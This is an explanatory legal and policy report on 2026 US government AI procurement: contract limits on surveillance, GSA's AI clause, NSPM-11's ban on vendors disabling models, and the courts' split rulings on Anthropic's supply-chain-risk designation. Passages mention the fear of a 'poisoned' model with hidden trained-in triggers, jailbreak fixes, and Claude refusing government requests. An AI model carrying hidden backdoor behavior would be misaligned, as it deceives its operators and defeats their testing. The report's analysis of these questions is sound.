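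OpenAI's contract arguably allowed the search on February 28 and prohibited it on March 2. The original wording barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An official could have argued that a search along one fence is not unconstrained, and that data anyone can buy is not private. The March addition prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, expressly including the use of "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI also says the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, cannot use its services without a new agreement.

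The addition opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer might argue that this limits the ban to what the law already forbids. A court might well reject that reading, because it would leave the words about purchased data with almost no effect.

The addition makes the department's dispute with Anthropic harder to understand. Three days after excluding Anthropic, the department accepted an explicit limit on a very similar practice from OpenAI. Perhaps the form of the agreement mattered more than its substance, since OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule and Anthropic had not. The department had also told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so officials may have believed they were giving nothing up.

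A named prohibition also stays the same when the law changes, while the scope of an "any lawful use" term changes with the law. If Congress banned the purchase of location data, the term would no longer cover it. If a future president loosened the internal rules, the term would permit more uses, and the developer would have agreed to them in advance.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for much of the federal government, first proposed an even broader term. Its March 6 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", and the draft overrode any conflicting vendor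 terms.

Hegseth's memorandum covered what a contract permits, while the ban on refusals also covered what the product does. The ban did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interpreted this to mean that GSA was targeting filters applied while a model is in use. Suppose an agency's security team asks for code that exploits a flaw in its own network. The vendor would have to remove a separate filter that blocked the request, but could leave the model unchanged if it refused because of its training. The security team sees a refusal in both cases and may be unable to tell whether the filter or the training caused it.

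Besides the license, industry objected to the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign components (even open-source ones) and GSA's use of an informal process, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* illustrates the problem for resellers with a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to answer for its AI provider's compliance with the whole clause, although it gets the model under click-through terms that it cannot negotiate.

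GSA conceded the main points in its revised draft of June 17, which dropped both the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals. According to Pullin and colleagues, the new license covered only the purposes in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfill it. In its August comments, the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but still objected to the clause's scope, its data ownership provisions, and duties that developers of open-weight models could not realistically meet (PSC, 2026).

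Other companies focused on the "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order and require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics and also reports concerns about the exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

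GSA adopted the final version of the clause at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19. It used a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms. But *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports no return of the broad license, and without that license an ordinary usage policy has much less to conflict with.

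The government kept other powers. It can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. It can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not understand the phrase. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text was a better balance but left an official "a little bit of room" to compel a vendor to act.

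The same administration thus gave up a term in civilian contracts that it punished a company for refusing in military ones. Procedure may partly explain the difference. GSA published its drafts, so the whole industry could object at once, including small resellers with no position on autonomous weapons. Developers negotiated over Hegseth's order separately and in private, each knowing that a rival might sign. The stakes also differ, since a civilian agency can usually cope with losing a chatbot for a week.

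### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that focuses more on who controls a model once the military depends on it than on what the model may do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war and the heads of intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to review and update their procurement processes. Trump wanted them to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, so that national security staff would no longer have worse models than the public. The memorandum does not require the agencies to publish the results.

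Buying from several vendors limits the damage if one withdraws. Trump also ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarizes this as a rule that nobody can disable, degrade or modify such a system without prior approval. The full text is stricter in that it covers capabilities a vendor has never used, but looser in that it covers only material modifications. It is unclear whether the wording about approval applies to modification alone. If it does, a vendor could not keep an off switch even if it promised to ask before using it.

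The memorandum does not bind companies directly. Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026), and a classified annex may add details.

An installed copy like Claude Gov already satisfies most of the rule, since the developer has no access to it. Making a hosted model comply is much harder. OpenAI's ability to update its own safeguards, which it presented in February as a strength of its agreement, looks like the kind of capability Trump told agencies to eliminate. Contract clauses also give little protection against adversaries. Iranian drone strikes earlier in 2026 cut power to Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

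A developer that discovers a flaw in its hosting software that lets some users read other people's prompts would normally install a fix at once and tell customers afterward. For a military system, it needs approval if the change is material, a term the memorandum doesn't define. A fix that only closes the hole probably isn't material, but a fix for a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) might be, because it could make the model refuse legitimate requests that it previously answered.

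Waiting for sign-off on an emergency fix would leave a known vulnerability open. A sensible contract would approve such fixes in advance and require prompt notice. GSA's June draft came close to this. According to Pullin and colleagues, it gave vendors seven days to report a change that might raise safety concerns, or required them to report it as soon as practicable after a security emergency.

Developers retire old models partly because running them ties up processors that newer models need. Under the rule, a developer could not retire a hosted model while the military still depended on it, unless the government agreed. The memorandum does not specify who would pay to keep the model running.

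Civilian agencies have no such veto. GSA's March draft called for vendors to make reasonable efforts to give them access to a new model before withdrawing the old one, with an overlap of 30 days when replacing a major version and 15 days for a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the final clause to private buyers because it combines notice of a change with access to the new model and a chance to test it. The military could negotiate a longer overlap with a fixed end date. That would also suit Hegseth, who complained in January about working with models that are "months or years old".

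**Suspected misuse.** Suppose the safeguards on a hosted model flag the base security office's search for profiles of local residents. With a business customer, the developer could suspend the account while it asked questions. With a government customer, suspension would prevent use, so the developer would need the government's permission, perhaps from the department it suspects. OpenAI said in February that it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. Termination also cuts off a hosted model, so a contract that followed the memorandum would have to delay that right or limit it to future work. The developer could complain to the contracting officer or an inspector general, or go to court, but the searches could continue in the meantime.

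There are good reasons for this rule. Safety filters make mistakes, and one that misreads a message could delay a medical evacuation. A company that sees only prompts also may not know what legal authority an analyst has. But the developer may be the only party outside the government that can notice misuse, and the rule takes away its power to stop that misuse.

The memorandum relies instead on commanders and agency heads, whom it makes accountable for protecting civil liberties. It also prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance." The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called this language lip service. The language would not settle the case of the base security office, because the department's lawyers had already decided that the search was lawful.

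Trump told agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report it to the White House within 30 days. A company that suspended service to one military command over suspected misuse, and later to another, could lose its work across the national security agencies.

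## Excluding a developer as a supply chain risk

A developer loses one customer when an agency cancels its contract. If the agency designates it a supply chain risk, it also loses business with the agency's other suppliers, which can no longer use its products in their work for the agency. Congress created this power to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computer systems. In March 2026, after negotiations over the limits on Claude failed, the Department of War used it against Anthropic, an American company to which it had granted a Top Secret facility clearance. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) called the designation unprecedented.

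### The two statutes

Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("the military statute"), in 2010 because it worried that the global market in computer equipment had left the Pentagon open to attacks on its networks. Only the military can use it. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 ("the 2018 act"), and the head of any executive agency can use it.

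| | The military statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces | Information technology more generally |
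| Required written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Main safeguard | Internal review by senior officials, and an explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond first, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court, with the usual appeals | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

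Much of the litigation depended on the difference between an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system and "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The safeguards also differ, because Congress wrote the military statute with foreign intelligence services and terrorists in mind. These groups generally have no right to a hearing, so Congress made officials check one another instead.

### The posts of February 27 and the designation of March 3

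At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade every contractor, supplier or partner of the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

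Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, from renting computers to Anthropic. It would also have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

The formal designation was much narrower. In a letter dated March 3, Hegseth used the military statute to exclude Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. He invoked the 2018 act separately. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received the notice under that act on March 4 and the written determination behind it only on March 19. Within days of the designation, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and extended the prohibition to contracts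 with defense companies.

Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post without waiting for paperwork. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff received internal messages to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers linked to the Defense Department.

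Other officials continued to deal with Anthropic after the designation. On March 4, the day after it, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy Mythos.

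### What the record showed about access

Michael wrote the department's whole case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He feared that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic fed it new data.

The evidence before the California court contradicted both points. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated in a declaration that an installed copy is fixed and that the company cannot access it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. Ramasamy also said that the cloud providers and the department test each new model by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Michael said that the department was also auditing the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended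 intrusions, but the government never claimed to have found any.

The government's account changed as the case went on. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he filed another declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They said the department now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" model with hidden behavior trained into it.

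A hidden behavior is a more serious worry than a remote off switch because testers can only check the situations they think of, and a developer that wanted to hide one would choose an unusual trigger. Any developer could do this, but the government argued that Anthropic was different because the department could no longer trust it.

### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Judge Rita Lin of the California court reviewed the two posts and the designation under the military statute. She temporarily blocked all three in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims by summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the parties do not dispute the important facts.

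**Retaliation.** The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing someone for protected speech, even with a measure it could lawfully take for another reason. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

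Government lawyers argued that Anthropic had only taken a bargaining position and that this was not speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had said publicly what he thought the government should not do with AI. She relied mostly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written that the risk rose from manageable to unacceptable during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which has no obvious bearing on how dangerous its software is.

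The timing is less clear than Lin suggested. She stressed that the posts came one day after Amodei's public refusal. But Hegseth had already threatened on February 24 to designate Anthropic and cut it off from other agencies if it rejected the contract term, without any condition about public statements. Lin replied that the press was already covering the dispute by then. She also cited a government brief that raised the risk of Anthropic secretly altering its model whatever the contract said, and took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which let Anthropic avoid designation by accepting the term.

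The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Courts then apply the *Pickering* test, from a 1968 Supreme Court case about a teacher, and weigh the speech against the government's practical needs. Lin held that the test did not apply, because a customer does not ban a company from all federal work or tell other businesses to shun it. She added that Anthropic would win even under the test, because the measures went far beyond addressing any risk of a tampered model. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when she asked whether the government could terminate a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

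**Prior process.** The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the company has a legal right to. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, damage to a company's reputation triggers this protection only if the company also loses a legal right or benefit. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1971 to a law under which officials posted the names of heavy drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both kinds of harm, because the government had branded it a threat and ended its right to compete for federal work.

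Lin drew heavily on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. In that case Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, had challenged its listing as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that without a specific need for urgency, the government must first share its unclassified evidence and let the company respond in writing. Lin saw no urgency in Anthropic's case, since the installed model could not change and the department decided when to deploy the next one. An early exchange would also have let Anthropic correct Michael's mistake about access.

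Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this alone met the military statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that the statute concerns covert acts and hacks, and that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She pointed to the discussion of counterfeit parts and malicious code in the Senate committee's report on the law, and to the phrase "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements" in the department's own 2012 instructions. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms.

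**Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth had signed the required statement that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. The law also required him to discuss the alternatives with Congress, but he sent several committees identical letters that did not mention any. One obvious alternative was Anthropic's offer to help move the department to another vendor. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganization had given his office the task, but the regulations had not changed.

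Lin also concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael wrote the justification on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday.

Anthropic lost entirely on its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers because neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed him to order every agency to drop one company. Lin found that Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked the power. So a future president might still be able to order all agencies to stop buying from a developer, if the reason is not retaliation. Anthropic also lost some claims against individual agencies that had not acted on Trump's post or had taken only interim steps.

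Lin decided to cancel both Hegseth's post and the designation under the military statute. She also decided to issue a permanent injunction, because cancellation alone would not have stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. In the Hesai case, the appeals court had sent the decision back to the department but left it in force in the meantime. Lin refused to do the same because the errors here went beyond procedure. She did not require anyone to buy Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department remained free to choose another provider.

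### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

Lin could not review the designation under the 2018 act, because Congress gave that job to the D.C. Circuit alone. The same three judges handled that case throughout, and in April they declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to MeriTalk.

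At the oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside much of what had troubled Lin. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Forget about all the crazy rhetoric." Even leaving aside the kill switch as well, he said, the department would still be worried that the model was unpredictable. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", meaning further limits that Anthropic might demand later.

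Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They began with the view that courts should defer more to the department when a question involves national security assessments. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, they then read "manipulate" in the definition of risk as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither reading includes a bad motive.

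Anthropic easily fits these definitions because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which means it controls how the product operates and declines to allow certain uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Claude had also refused government users' requests more than once, so the judges did not have to rely on hypothetical refusals.

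The majority's argument does not depend on a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Even if an installed copy is safe from interference, the military will want its successor within months. This is the government's best answer to the evidence about access, and Lin had given it less attention. She had pointed out that the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. Those tests might reveal that a new model refuses tasks the previous one accepted, but they would not give the department a new model without those refusals.

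The two courts reached opposite conclusions about less intrusive measures from similar paperwork. The majority held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every use each prime contractor might make of Claude. That reason is sensible, but Lin had found nothing in the record before her to suggest that Hegseth had considered any alternative.

The 2018 act also requires notice before an exclusion, and Hegseth had skipped it on grounds of urgency. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge". The department had sent its supporting materials to Anthropic on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had denied reconsideration on June 3. The majority rejected the due process claim for the same reason, adding that the need to move quickly justified hearing from the company after the exclusion.

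This reasoning assumes that people are as open to argument after a decision as before it. In February, Hegseth had told the public that his decision on Anthropic was final. In the Hesai case, the same court had declined to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The department also allowed up to six months to remove the software, which weakens the claim that immediate action was needed.

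The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim for lack of causation. The majority agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting "greater governmental regulation of AI technology".

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson had already called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Her dissent concerned only the meaning of "supply chain risk".

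Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. In the 2018 act, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson concluded that it covers only acts of the same kind, which she described as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the legislative history, which concerns "nefarious actors". On her reading, the act does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

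She also argued that if enforcing a limit counts as manipulation, as it does under the majority's definition, then a contractor willing and able to enforce its limits presents a certainty of manipulation rather than a risk. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

Henderson better explains why Congress wrote the law. The majority's reading makes the word "maliciously" nearly redundant, because a supplier that maliciously adds a function to a product has also manipulated it. But "honest and upfront" describes Anthropic's contract better than it describes Claude, because nobody can list Claude's refusals in advance, and a refusal can surprise a customer even if the developer has hidden nothing.

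### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different government actions. Lin set aside the posts and the designation under the military statute, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act. The majority there said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the military statute's narrower definition. A supplier can plausibly be "any person" who might "manipulate" a product under the 2018 act without being an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system under the military statute. The department therefore kept the broader power, which applies to more of its systems, and lost the narrower one.

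The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, since both designations followed from Hegseth's determination of March 3 and Michael's memorandum. They differ partly because Lin was also judging the posts, which contained insults and a ban on private business. The courts also described the speech at issue differently. The D.C. Circuit's stated conclusion was about Anthropic's support for AI regulation, while Lin was concerned with its public criticism of the department's demand. An official might not care about the company's views on regulation and still want to punish it for making the dispute public.

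The two courts disagree about why the department acted. Judge Lin found that speech was a substantial motive and that the government had not shown it would have acted without that motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the refusal to sign explained the exclusion. For now, neither finding overrides the other, because Lin has no authority over the 2018 act and the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California.

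### What contractors may do with Claude

Under the two rulings, the position in early December 2026 is roughly this:

| What a contractor wants to do | Status |
|---|---|
| Deliver Claude, or a product that contains it, to the Department of War | Barred by the exclusion under the 2018 act |
| Hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on the department's work | Barred by the same exclusion |
| Let its engineers use commercial Claude to write code or reports for a defense contract | Unclear |
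| Use Claude on a contract with a civilian agency | Generally allowed, if that contract permits it |
| Use Claude in its own business, or sell services to Anthropic | Allowed |

A company that builds radar software for the Air Force might use an ordinary Claude subscription to find bugs. Claude would not be in the finished product, and Anthropic would not be a subcontractor. Government lawyers defending the designation under the military statute accepted that a contractor could use Claude in this way. The D.C. Circuit similarly described the 2018 act as a power to bar contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier to perform an agency's work.

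But the chief information officer's instructions applied to all contracts with defense companies, and MeriTalk reported in April that the supply chain risk label blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models "on defense contracts". A cautious lawyer would tell the radar company not to use Claude on the Air Force project until the contracting officer answers in writing.

Many companies may not think it is worth the trouble to keep Claude out of one team's tools while allowing it in another's, and to be able to prove it later. Attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If enough contractors stop, the exclusion will have some of the effect of the commercial ban that Lin struck down, even though no official ordered it.

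### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that American businesses would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

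Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for taking key definitions from a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse predicted one here, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The exclusion stays in force while the request is pending.

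Appeals in the California case go to the Ninth Circuit. The government appealed Lin's temporary order on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her final judgment has since replaced that order, and it is unclear whether the government has appealed the judgment. If the Ninth Circuit hears an appeal and agrees with Lin about the motive, two appeals courts will have given different explanations for decisions that Hegseth made on the same day. The Supreme Court would then have a good reason to step in.

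### Ordinary license terms as a security risk

The trade association CCIA objects that the D.C. Circuit's ruling treats openly stated license terms as a danger to national security. Suppose a company sells the Army mapping software for 500 users, and the program blocks the 501st. The Army agreed to that limit when it bought the license, and nobody would call this sabotage. But it fits the majority's definitions, because the company controls how its product operates so as to decline to allow a use.

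The majority could answer that meeting the definition is only the first step. An agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, and no sensible secretary would make those findings about a user limit. But the findings protect a supplier only if courts examine them, and the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's with little difficulty. Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in this case, as did former military leaders and a group of OpenAI and Google employees. Only one outside brief, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government.

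The government replies that it must be able to rely on what it buys. Thayer makes the same argument but accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The argument makes sense from the user's point of view. If Claude refuses to translate an intercepted message during a battle, the analyst has the same problem whether Anthropic acted from conscience or malice.

Doubts about Claude's reliability are a good reason not to buy it, and Lin agreed that the department could stop using it. It is harder to explain why the department also needed a security designation. Its best reason is that Claude is often built into other companies' products, so canceling Anthropic's own contract would not remove it from them. Lin suggested using the ordinary rules that restrict subcontracts with companies barred from federal work, but those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products,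 and commercial Claude may well be one. The department could still have told its prime contractors not to deliver products containing Claude and written this into new contracts. That would have taken longer, but the removal schedule gave the department six months.

The government's argument also applies to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI says it keeps control over its cloud safeguards, which would let it block a military request while the model is in use. Anthropic could not do that. Under the majority's definition, OpenAI presents at least as clear a risk of manipulation as Anthropic does. The department signed a contract with OpenAI on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. He may have had good reasons to trust OpenAI more, but the definition did not require him to give any.

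The ruling means a developer can lose more business by refusing the department's terms. Before, a developer that rejected the "any lawful use" clause lost a sale. Now the secretary can also remove its products from the work of every military contractor, and a court will probably accept the secretary's explanation. Anthropic could absorb the loss because most of its customers have nothing to do with defense, but a startup that sells mainly to military contractors would probably accept the terms.

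## Compelling a developer to supply its model

Excluding Anthropic reduced the company's business but could not get the Department of War the version of Claude it wanted, whereas an order under the Defense Production Act might have. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he might use the Act to make the company supply Claude on the department's terms. He never issued the order, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed it.

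Hegseth also left unclear what he would order. He could have demanded faster delivery of a model Anthropic already sold, the same model without its usage policy, or a retrained model that no longer refused certain requests. The government's legal position weakens as the demand moves from delivery toward redesign.

### Priority and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry toward military needs. Its main powers of compulsion are in Title I. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides them into a power to put the government's orders ahead of other customers' and a much broader power over contracts and supplies.

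The president can require that a defense order "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". If a factory has promised 500 pumps to a chemical company for June and the Navy places a priority order for 300, the factory must fill the Navy's order first, even if that makes the chemical company's pumps late. The military uses this power regularly, including for software and IT services.

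The president can also "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any company he finds capable of it. A power called allocation lets him decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what terms. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. In the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who says presidents have otherwise barely used allocation since the 1950s.

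The president must consider any Title I order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which is not a demanding test. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two further findings, that the material is scarce and essential to national defense and that the government cannot meet its needs without causing "appreciable hardship" in the civilian market. The statute requires these findings only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, although the report treats them as conditions for every use of Title I. A president would have to make both findings to ration advanced processors nationwide, but probably not to order one model from one developer.

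Willfully disobeying an order is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives. The government can also ask a judge to enforce the order, and a company that defied the judge would be in contempt of court.

A company that obeys an order is protected from liability for doing so. If the Navy's order makes the pump factory late, the chemical company cannot collect damages for the delay, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to a manufacturer that delivered airliners late because of military demand during the Vietnam War.

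The protection does not cover the company's own losses. Makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military had ordered under the Act, settled lawsuits by veterans and then asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), holding that the Act gave the companies a defense against liability but no right to repayment. A developer could be in the same position if the military compelled it to supply a model and the model's use contributed to killing the wrong people.

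### When the Act expires

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force, but most of its powers will lapse on December 11 unless Congress renews them. Congress last renewed them in a stopgap spending law. The relevant section, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces the old expiry date of September 30 and changes nothing else in the Act. President Trump signed the law on September 2, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The votes are weak evidence of support for the Act, because the law funded most of the government.

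The Defense Production Act could lapse again. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. A lapse would suspend the power to issue new orders but not the protection for companies that had obeyed earlier ones. That protection is among the few provisions with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

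Congress may also narrow Title I. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The limit would restrain presidents less than it seems to, because they can declare national emergencies themselves and often keep them in effect for years.

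### Earlier uses on AI

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. Developers had to report their safety-test results, their training runs, and how they protected model weights. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was probably more than any model then on the market had used.

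Rozenshtein thinks this precedent helps both sides. It would have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But requiring a company to report on a product is very different from requiring it to supply that product, and Republicans had called even the reporting rules "overreach".

In April 2026 Trump invoked Title III of the Defense Production Act to increase natural gas capacity. Title III offers companies loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. In October he used the Act again to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

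### Delivering an existing model sooner

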